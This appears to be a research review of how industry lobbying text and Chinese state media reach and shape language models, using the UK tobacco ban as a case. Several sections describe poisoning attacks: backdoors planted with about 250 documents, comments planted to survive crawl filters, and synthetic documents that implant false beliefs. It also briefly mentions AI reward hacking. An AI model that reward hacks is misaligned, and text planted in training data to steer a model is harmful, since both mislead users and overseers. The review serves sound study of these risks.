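# How commercially motivated web content shapes what language models say on contested regulatory questions

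## How a company's words can end up in a chatbot's answer

Language models are computer programs that generate text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. A model learns to write from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Much of the content on the web is published to sell something.

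Some of that material is plain advertising. Some is also meant to keep a market open, as when a casino group argues against limits on stakes or a cigarette maker argues against a sales ban. Both are commercially motivated content, meaning any text that someone publishes to sell a product or to protect the market for it. Such content matters most on contested regulatory questions, where informed parties disagree about how the law should treat a product or industry. No single fact can settle such a question, so the wording of an answer is important. The worry is that models pick up an industry's framing and present it as neutral background. To test that, one first has to know how a web page gets into a chatbot's reply.

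### Training and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Most pages leave a small shift in which words the model tends to put after others, but the finished model holds no copy of them.

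Few companies disclose their pretraining data, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text. A seven-page lobbying paper comes to a few thousand tokens, roughly a billionth of the total, so one document has almost no effect, but repetition might. If a warning that a tobacco ban will expand the black market appears on thousands of pages, a model becomes more likely to produce it, even if all the pages rely on the same weak study. This would be a source-frequency effect, a change in what a model says that comes from how often a claim appears and not from how well it is supported. The Olmo team removes duplicate documents, which reduces the effect of one press release posted on hundreds of sites, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

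A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then teach it how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take, in a stage called post-training. They give the model example answers to imitate, then pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally rewards for good results. Post-training took about 9 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with about 47 for everything before it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how text about AI in the training data affects models' behaviour, reports reusing the Olmo examples and pairs, which comprise 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs covering chat, mathematics, coding and other topics.

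In post-training, developers can correct what a model picked up in pretraining by giving it example answers that attribute a disputed claim to whoever makes it, or that set out the opposing case. The examples can also add a slant of their own. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the positions models take in eight policy areas with the positions in their training documents. The two were closely correlated (0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match). In Olmo 3, the only model whose post-training data they could examine, the direction of its opinions was already visible after pretraining. The example answers leaned the same way, and significantly more strongly in five of the eight areas.

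A correlation across eight policy areas cannot show that the documents caused the opinions, and left-right politics is different from commercial framing. The models also generally favoured more environmental protection and opposed liberal economic policy, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of industry capture.

In retrieval, the software searches for pages or documents relevant to a user's question and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question, without changing the model's parameters. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, describe a system that takes a query *x*, draws on pieces of information *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and generates an output *y*. One of those pieces may be a company's web page. A single page can strongly influence the answer because it may be one of only a few the model receives, and it can do so on the day it goes online. Some marketers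 now write pages specifically for chatbots to retrieve, a practice they call generative engine optimisation (GEO).

For example, a model whose training data ends in 2025 can draw only on the debate over the UK's Tobacco and Vapes Bill. With retrieval, it can find that the Bill became law in April 2026, as Partridge (2026) reported for the Association of Directors of Public Health in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*.

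Wu and Bao focus mainly on companies paying a chatbot's operator to insert sponsored text among the retrieved pages. This advertising, sold by the platform, raises different problems from text that a company publishes on the open web for people and crawlers to find.

### Who pays for the text

Affiliate pages are the most openly commercial kind of commercial web content. They look like reviews and rank the "best" betting apps or crypto exchanges, but the site earns a commission from the company when a reader signs up. Companies and trade bodies also write press releases and pay to distribute them, and news sites may reprint them with light changes. A company can also pay a publication to run a sponsored article that resembles the publication's ordinary journalism. Sponsored articles are a form of native advertising, which means adverts designed to resemble the media around them.

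Executives also write under their own names. In June 2026 *Civil Service World*, a magazine for British officials, ran *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (Nixon, 2026), by the head of Philip Morris International's UK and Ireland business. The introduction presents the law as a step forward and names the author's employer, but someone who paraphrases the argument can easily leave the employer out.

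Trade associations publish reports and position papers funded by their member companies' subscriptions. These can make the same arguments as a company's own lobbying, but under a less familiar name. *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries' Corporate Political Activity Research* examined the Portuguese alcohol industry's political messages using press releases and reports from the websites of five trade associations.

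Company text also reaches the web through consultation responses. When a government asks for views on a proposed rule, companies pay staff or consultants to write in, and public bodies often publish the responses. Parliament's website, for example, hosts a submission from the tobacco company Imperial Brands (2024). In September 2026 a government watchdog published a letter from a tobacco importers' trade body on GOV.UK, in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC correspondence* (2026), to meet international transparency rules on contact with the industry. Those rules are meant to expose lobbying, but they also put industry text on some of the most trusted domains on the web, where any filter that rates pages by domain will tend to accept it.

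### Industry framing, and a law that shows it

Industry framing is a choice of terms, comparisons, emphasis and omissions that favours an industry's preferred policy, whether or not each statement is true. Framing is hard to detect because a fact-checker could pass every sentence.

In late 2023 the UK government proposed a generational sales ban, which would permanently prohibit selling tobacco to anyone born after 31 December 2008. Matthes, Legg and colleagues (2025), in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, studied how tobacco and nicotine companies and their allies responded. They obtained consultation responses from a journalist who had filed a freedom-of-information request, and downloaded all 56 pieces of written evidence to a parliamentary committee. After excluding organisations with no known industry link, they had 12 consultation responses and 31 pieces of evidence.

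The resulting 43 submissions came from 33 organisations. Four were transnational tobacco companies, and ten more had known current ties to one, through funding, membership or a third organisation. Those 14 accounted for 42% of these industry-linked submissions. The rest came from cigar and other tobacco specialists, vape firms and retailers. The full consultation drew almost 120,000 responses, of which around 90,000 were suspected bots.

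Four researchers then coded the documents with a scheme from Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, which sorts corporate arguments by how they present the people involved, the problem and the solution. The submitters presented the companies as lawful employers and even as champions of public health. Three of the four tobacco companies said they supported the government's smoke-free goal but opposed the ban. The submitters treated harm from tobacco as a small problem or someone else's, arguing that youth smoking was already falling and that cigars were nothing like cigarettes. They called the ban unnecessary, discriminatory and bad for the economy, and said it would backfire by increasing illicit trade and violence against shop staff. They proposed instead a minimum age of 21, exemptions for heated tobacco, education, and stiffer penalties for rogue shops.

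Of the 33 organisations, 29 opposed the ban. The other four, which sold nicotine products and had no current tie to a tobacco company, supported it or took no position, but joined the tobacco companies in opposing restrictions on vape flavours, packaging or displays. Companies' positions matched the products they sold. The harshest language came from third parties, such as a think tank that called health officials "paternalist fantasists". One harm-reduction group denied any industry ties although it had received tobacco company money.

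Matthes and colleagues favour tobacco control and hoped their work would help the Bill pass. They also coded each argument by how it works, without testing whether it is correct, so its category is not evidence against it.

Imperial's submission is an example of the technique. It calls the ban "unworkable and unenforceable" and cites South Africa, where the illicit market flourished after the government outlawed tobacco sales during the pandemic. But South Africa stopped sales to all existing smokers at once, whereas the British ban takes effect on the day the first people it covers turn 18, so nobody loses a right to buy that they already had. The submission also cites "KPMG research" on illicit cigarettes, with a link to Philip Morris International's website. It quotes the Regulatory Policy Committee's ratings of parts of the government's impact assessment as "satisfactory" and "weak",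 but omits the committee's overall verdict, given five weeks earlier, that the assessment was fit for purpose. That verdict rests only on the estimates of costs to business and the analysis of small firms, but Imperial was complaining about those costs.

### One question, two accurate answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the UK's generational tobacco ban will do. An answer in the industry's frame could read:

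> From January 2027, UK shops will have to refuse to sell tobacco, including cigars and heated tobacco, to adults born on or after 1 January 2009. By the end of 2050, they will refuse customers aged 41 but serve those aged 42. The government's assessment puts the direct cost to business at £155.8 million a year. New Zealand planned a similar ban and dropped it. Official modelling suggests smoking could fall from 12.4% in 2023 to 4.9% by 2100 without the new law.

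A regulator might put it this way:

> From January 2027, it will be illegal to sell tobacco to anyone in the UK born on or after 1 January 2009, so the legal age will keep rising until nobody can buy it. Smoking kills about 75,000 people a year in the UK, and around 83% of smokers start in their teens. Official modelling suggests the policy could cut the smoking rate to 1.5% by 2056. The government estimates a net benefit of about £30.4 billion over 30 years, after subtracting losses to business.

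Both versions are accurate, and they share most of their sources. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill RPC opinion* (2024) gives the annual cost and the net benefit in the same table. The two smoking forecasts come from one model, which Bauld presented to local councils. The points about deaths and people who start smoking as teenagers are on the NHS's public information page *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). Yet someone who read the industry version would probably think the bill was an expensive nuisance aimed at a habit already dying out, while someone who read the other would probably think it was an overdue health measure.

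Health campaigners also select their evidence. *The Smokefree Generation*, a guide from the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), responds to concerns about shopkeepers by citing a survey that ASH commissioned, in which 51% of small tobacco retailers supported the new age-of-sale rule and 26% opposed it. An audit that used health campaigners' wording as its neutral baseline would count every departure from that wording as industry influence.

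### What it takes to show absorption

If a chatbot did produce the answer about 41-year-olds and business costs, the conclusion that the tobacco industry had influenced it would be right only if three things were true.

For industry content to shape a chatbot's answer, it must have reached the model through training or retrieval. A resemblance between the answer and that content is not enough to show this, because the model could have drawn on other sources. *Stakeholders without a stake* (Bates, 2026), an individual commentator's newsletter post, calls the smoke-free generation policy pointless and overhyped, and a model could pick up similar criticism there. It could also take the business costs directly from the government's figures.

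The content must also have changed the answer. Showing this requires comparing the answer with what the same model would have written without the content. A model that has never processed any of Imperial's submission may still reply sympathetically to someone who asks whether the ban is "nanny-state nonsense".

The answer must also have dropped the source's interest. "Imperial Brands, which sells cigarettes, argues that the ban is unenforceable" fairly reports a position, while "The ban is unenforceable" presents the same claim as fact. Source loss means that information about who made a claim, and with what interest, disappears between a document and a model's answer. It can begin before any model is involved, as with the KPMG link and the group that denied its funding, and a model's answer can hardly include an interest that was hidden in its sources.

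Each kind of evidence bears on a different one of these links. Searches of training data can establish that commercial text reached a model, and citation audits, which record the sources a chatbot names, can offer similar evidence for retrieval. Records of paid campaigns show that a company tried to exert influence. Controlled experiments, in which researchers add or remove documents and hold the rest constant, can test whether the text changed a model's answers. In stance audits, researchers ask a chatbot set questions and score its answers, as they have done on gambling and tobacco. These audits can detect when a chatbot uses an industry's framing without mentioning the industry's interest, but they cannot trace where the model got that framing.

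## Commercial text in training data, and how much of it changes a model

A lobbying paper can influence a model through training only if it gets through developers' data cleaning before pretraining and there is enough similar text to shift what the model learns. Researchers have studied both conditions, but almost never to learn about lobbying.

### How much of the data is commercial

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists eBay, Wikipedia, the blog host Blogspot and the European Union's official site among the archive's most frequent domains in December 2025.

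In 2023 The Washington Post examined one training dataset, Google's C4, a filtered version of a single Common Crawl snapshot. Two of the newspaper's staff describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They first planned to sort the 1,000 largest domains by hand, but those held only 8% of the tokens. They ended up covering all 15.7 million domains, and used categories from the analytics firm Similarweb to label about two-thirds of them. Gizmodo reported that Google Patents, the largest site, supplied 0.46% of the tokens and Wikipedia 0.19%.

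Sorting by website is a poor way to find commercial text because one newspaper's domain can hold reporting, sponsored articles and reprinted press releases. It can also mislead about subject matter. The cryptocurrency news outlet CryptoSlate found two "crypto-adjacent" sites high in the C4 ranking, one of them 16th, but noted that neither necessarily carries content about cryptocurrency.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted individual web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels, and ran the smaller model over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. The two models agreed on a page's format about 92% of the time when the large model was confident.

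Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens. Organisational news, which includes press releases and company blogs, made up 3.4%, spam and short adverts 2.2%, and organisations' "about" pages 1.7%. These four formats total almost 19%, but the commercial share of the web could be higher or lower. Some of these pages belong to universities, charities and government agencies. But a page ranking the best betting apps would probably count as a listicle (3.1%) or a personal blog (22.9%), and a sponsored article might well count as news (9.0%).

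Most commercial text, such as a page selling running shoes, also has nothing to do with regulation. The topic labels are too broad to identify the text that does, since gambling falls under games and regulation shares a category with insurance and credit cards. Commercial text is clearly a large part of what models learn from, but none of these figures measures how much of it contains arguments about the law.

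### What the filters take out

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects, and some advertising is never collected at all. Common Crawl saves each page without running its scripts, so it misses the adverts those scripts fetch from automated auctions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found only empty placeholders where such adverts would appear (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). A casino's banner advert sold this way never reaches the model, although the article beside it might.

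Software then pulls the main text out of each page and drops menus and other boilerplate. Next, developers use simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, which catches a lot of keyword-stuffed marketing. For an English-language dataset, they also remove pages in other languages.

More than half of the documents in several widely used pretraining datasets appear more than once, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Deduplication removes the extra copies but leaves one of each, so a widely reprinted press release stays in the data.

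Graf and colleagues measured how much text is lost at each stage for reader comments, which anyone can post on someone else's website. They scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated an attack by replacing the real comments with their own text, without posting anything online. About 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction. Of the pages that carried them, 29% passed the simple rules, 40% of those passed the language filters, and 47% of those passed a final quality filter. Pages with ordinary comments survived the filters about as often. Together, these rates mean an attacker could get text into about 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3.

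The quality filter at the end matters most for industry text. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular ones. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that estimates how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext scores how closely a page's wording resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers kept the top-scoring tokens, about 30 billion of their 200 billion, and looked at how the mix of formats changed.

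| Page format | Before quality filter | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

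The DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu filters both cut product pages by more than half and greatly increase the share of text that reads like an encyclopaedia entry or a research paper. DCLM-fasttext also removes most press releases and company blogs, while FineWeb-Edu keeps most of them.

A trade association's report on gambling taxes would probably survive this filtering. It passes the simple rules because it contains thousands of words of grammatical English, with few odd symbols and little repetition, on a site that no blocklist includes. Deduplication leaves at least one copy. Its definitions, statistics and references make it resemble the formats that both quality filters favour, and neither filter uses information about who paid for the text. In their definitions, Wettig and colleagues warn of a similar problem with an organisation's "about" page, which can look like a knowledge article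 even though nobody has verified it and it may contain self-promotion. Neither team put lobbying papers through the filters, so the report's survival is a prediction based on how the filters work.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and commands but kept about two-thirds of the claims planted to shift a model's opinions. A rewrite could easily keep a trade body's claim but drop the trade body's name, and the source would then be lost before training began.

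### More pages, better recall

The basic evidence that frequency in training data affects what models learn concerns facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both a trivia question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The pattern held across several datasets and for models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence. Giving a model relevant documents through retrieval made it less dependent on what it had learned in pretraining.

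Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most topics on the web are rare. This could matter for regulation. Thousands of independent pages discuss whether smoking causes cancer, but far fewer pages discuss how heated tobacco is taxed, and many of those may come from companies that sell it.

A count of relevant pages is not enough to tell what happens when the pages disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the right solution a probability of 50%.

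When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favored the right solution 59% of the time. When every wrong solution followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Training partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones, except when the false rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case, the right solution kept a small advantage.

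Lobbying messages are consistent by design. Many submissions responding to the UK tobacco ban made the same claim about the black market. This makes Krestnikov's result suggestive, but his models are tiny by current standards, and a policy argument is not false in the way that a wrong sum is. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition within a single prompt can also sway a model, though this involves no learning.

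### A share of the data or a number of documents

One lobbying paper makes up about a billionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If a document's influence depended on its share of the total, companies would have to publish more as datasets grew to maintain the same influence.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for one kind of attack, the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

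A backdoor trigger is an unusual string that appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents train the model to respond to it differently. Tobacco bans are discussed on thousands of competing pages from health agencies, journalists and campaigners, so evidence that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show that 250 lobbying papers can change a model's view of the bans.

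Graf and colleagues ran an experiment closer to commercial persuasion. They wrote short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company in each of three rival pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of all tokens. They then compared the probability a model assigned to each sentence it had not trained on with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the company names swapped.

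Without any planted text, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons, close to chance. This rose to 63.7% at the lowest rate of planted text, one token in 100,000, and to 71.2% at the middle rate. The highest rate raised it almost no further.

These results also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so each share corresponds to a number of tokens. Around 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 percentage points. Around 280,000 shifted a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its training data. That is about as much text as 50 lobbying papers of seven pages each. But the planted texts were thousands of copies of a few dozen blunt endorsements, on questions where most people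 have no strong opinion. Much of a real lobbying paper is about other things, and it faces organised opposition.

Post-training then removed most of the effect. The researchers fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that did not mention the companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest rate, but the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the promoted company's advantage, measured against an untouched model, fell from 19 points to 2.6. The advantage vanished when the planted text had no question and answer labels, the format most like ordinary web writing. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more post-training. If the trend continues, a modest amount of brand promotion in pretraining would leave little trace in a finished chatbot.

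### Teaching a model something false

Other researchers add text after pretraining, which takes less compute and gives them more control. In synthetic document finetuning, they have one model write thousands of invented articles, reports and textbook extracts that treat some claim as true, then train another model on them. They say this changes the second model's beliefs, meaning roughly that its answers stay consistent across different questions and when someone challenges it.

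Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts this way, one at a time, mostly in a model with 70 billion parameters. The facts ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to absurd, such as a false law of gravity. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

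The model applied the claims as well as repeating them. After training on documents that said bakers set their ovens to 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. It kept to most of the false claims even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something untrue, though the absurd claims were less stable.

The false beliefs also emerged with fewer documents, typically between 2,000 and 10,000, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. With the number of documents fixed, a wider range of document types and contexts had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but made it apply the claim much more in related tasks. A well-funded campaign naturally produces this variety when it puts the same message into press releases, opinion columns, research reports and consultation responses.

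The researchers also varied how credible the documents looked. They attributed the claims to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the choice made no real difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. If this carries over to lobbying, a famous name on a report would add little, but a technical style might help. They did not test documents that openly came from someone with a financial interest in the claim.

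This is a much more favourable setting for persuasion than the open web. Half of the documents in the extra training pushed a single claim, and no post-training followed to weaken it. The study also covered only facts, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs, about what ought to happen, among the things they left untested.

### From facts to values

Most disputes about regulation involve values as well as facts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model show more concern for animals. Their training documents took the form of institutional reports and policy papers. These presented animal welfare as something that sophisticated organisations naturally consider, and linked it to efficiency and innovation, without ever saying outright that anyone should care about animals. A company could present its preferred policy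 in the same way, as the sensible choice that serious institutions have already made.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on about 3,000 documents, and it scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning that they had written. A model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content scored 40%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. They also report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, which seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding about credibility. Such appeals may matter more for values than for facts, but neither team tested that.

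When the researchers continued training on unrelated instructions, the advantage of the documents disappeared after 5,000 examples, which matches what Graf and colleagues found for brands. By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* found that documents about AI systems behaving well or badly made models behave correspondingly, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that this effect persisted through post-training. That project generated about a billion tokens of synthetic text for roughly $500, compared with about 5 million tokens for the animal documents. The larger amount of text may explain why the effect lasted, but the models, topics and post-training also differed.

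A change in what a model says about a subject may also leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test, is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view even in debate, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that tends to follow when a model learns to reward hack. So a model could come to call stake limits "unworkable" when asked directly without changing the advice it gives a person with a gambling problem, or its advice could change while its stated view stayed the same.

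### The politics of the data

These experiments all change the training data and measure the effect on the model. Ceron and colleagues, discussed earlier, instead compared existing training data with the political opinions of existing models. They sampled about 474,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset, and smaller numbers from the training data of Falcon 2 and Pythia. They then used language models to label each document's political leaning and its position on eight policy areas.

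Only about 5% of pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in pretraining and by more than six to one in Olmo 3's example answers. To find the models' own positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They phrased each statement 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

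The average correlation of 0.88 between data and models is less informative than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per policy area. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own training data.

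On balance, the text in the datasets opposed liberal economic policy, as did the models' output, and the opposition was stronger in the pretraining data than in the post-training data. Product pages may be plentiful, but they mostly advertise products and contain few arguments about markets. The study cannot detect narrow industry arguments. A claim that a sales ban will expand the black market could appear in a document that the classifier labels politically neutral, and a model could learn that claim while still favouring strong regulation in general.

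### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to vary the amount of industry text in a model's training data and measure how its answers about regulation change. There seems to be no such study among arXiv preprints posted since the start of 2025, though one may exist in a journal or inside a company. The closest substitutes are Graf and colleagues' work on commercial preferences about brands and Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work with policy-style documents, but neither used an industry's text on policy.

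A good experiment would need several models that differ only in the added text. One could train on real industry submissions about gambling or tobacco, another on the same amount of material from health campaigners, and a third on unrelated documents of similar length and style. All would then go through the same post-training, because post-training may remove much of the effect. The researchers would ask neutrally worded questions about the law and score which considerations each answer includes and omits, and whether it attributes the industry's claims to the industry.

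All of this is feasible. Graf and colleagues trained each of their largest models in about nine hours, and researchers have already run a broadly similar experiment using Chinese state media as the added text.

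## State media in training data, the most fully traced case

The experiment with Chinese state media is one of six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The researchers looked for text from the Chinese state in training data, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, trained a model on it to see what changed, and compared chatbots' answers across languages. Nobody seems to have traced commercial content through as many of the steps between publication and a chatbot's answer.

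The team calls the effect institutional influence and does not limit it to governments. They warn in their abstract that "states and powerful institutions" now have more reason to use the media to shape what models write. A tobacco company or a trade association could fit that description, but how much of the evidence applies to such groups depends on what each study measured.

### Official text in an open dataset

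The researchers used 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party, as samples of what they call state-coordinated media, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. They then searched for this material in CulturaX, an open dataset that contains 189.5 million documents in Chinese and was built from five collections of crawled web pages.

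According to the project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the researchers used software to break each document into five-word sequences and calculate its cosine similarity to the state articles. This measure is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. For two articles of equal length, a score of 0.2 means roughly a fifth of the sequences are the same, so a matching document may contain only some passages from an official text.

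About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher among documents naming political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. It was highest for documents that mentioned plenums, the meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains. A developer who blocked every official outlet would therefore still collect most of the material, often with no sign of its origin.

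The researchers also point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. This comparison is lopsided because they counted official wording wherever it appeared but Wikipedia only on its own domain, although other sites copy Wikipedia too.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

CulturaX is public, but the training data behind ChatGPT and Claude is not, and their developers could have filtered out state media. Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases from memory. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, then gave each model the first half of each phrase and asked it to continue. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's ending was less than 40% of its length.

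The five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the ordinary ones. A model that had never processed a phrase would rarely guess ten words of it, so this is good evidence that the wording was in the training data. It does not show whether the text affected the models' answers to political questions, or which pages the wording came from, since critics who quote a slogan also put it on the web.

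Messing, one of the researchers, later built a website that repeats the main tests on newer models and reports much higher memorisation rates. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test, which are listed on the project's *Memorization Evidence* page. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and the new scoring method looks for the best match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. The newer models were also told to continue the text without commenting on it. These changes don't affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones within a single model, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

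### Adding state articles to a model

The third study tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of documents. The sets were scripted state articles, unscripted text from state-controlled media, and general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They asked the resulting models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with one from Llama 2 without the extra training.

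After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese (50% would mean no difference). The researchers also asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country" and referred to "people's democracy".

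The project page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so the 80% figure is not the effect of scripted news alone. General web text may have had an effect because it already contains official wording and little criticism, or because any extra Chinese text changes a model that learned mostly from English. But scripted articles had the largest effect, followed by other state media. All the documents were in Chinese, so this ordering is hard to explain unless their content mattered.

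The effect also spread to other languages. It was weaker in English and largest in languages with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts as much as a complete reversal. The experiment also gave the articles more influence than they would have in ordinary pretraining. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that recently added documents affect a model more, and advises caution about the result. Commercial post-training might weaken the effect further, as it did in Graf and colleagues' experiment with company endorsements. Still, 6,400 articles is a small number, within the range that Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false fact.

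### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, but the Llama experiment suggested a way to test them. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given person is a good leader, and filled them in to make 828 questions about the leaders and institutions of six countries. They asked the models every question in both languages and translated the answers so that a judge could compare each pair in one language. In the main human test, nine annotators compared answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing each answer's original language. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China. On questions about other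 countries, the figure was 52.8%, which was not meaningfully different from chance.

Both answers come from the same model, so comparing them across languages holds the developer, model size and training data date constant. If OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 polite about foreign governments, that politeness should appear in English too. The main difference is the text the model learned from in each language, and the Chinese state has far more control over what people publish in Chinese. The questions about other countries provide a second check. If answers in Chinese were warmer in general, or if translation made them sound warmer, the annotators should have found the same gap for every country.

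The fifth study used questions from real users, because few people ask a chatbot whether China is an autocracy. The researchers took 822 political questions in Chinese from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and translated them into English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government than the English one nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. Language models did some of the judging, and GPT-4o judged its own answers, but a preference for its own writing would not explain the gap because it wrote both answers in each pair.

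The control is imperfect because post-training may not work equally well in every language, and a developer might make a model more cautious about Chinese politics when the user writes in Chinese. Some of the favourable Chinese text must also reflect what its writers sincerely believe.

AI companies' caution is a plausible rival explanation, because models also treat restrictive governments gently in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked 10 commercial models seven questions in English. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan and the UK than in China or Saudi Arabia. The board could not determine why, but suggested biases in the training data and companies' concern about legal risk as possible causes.

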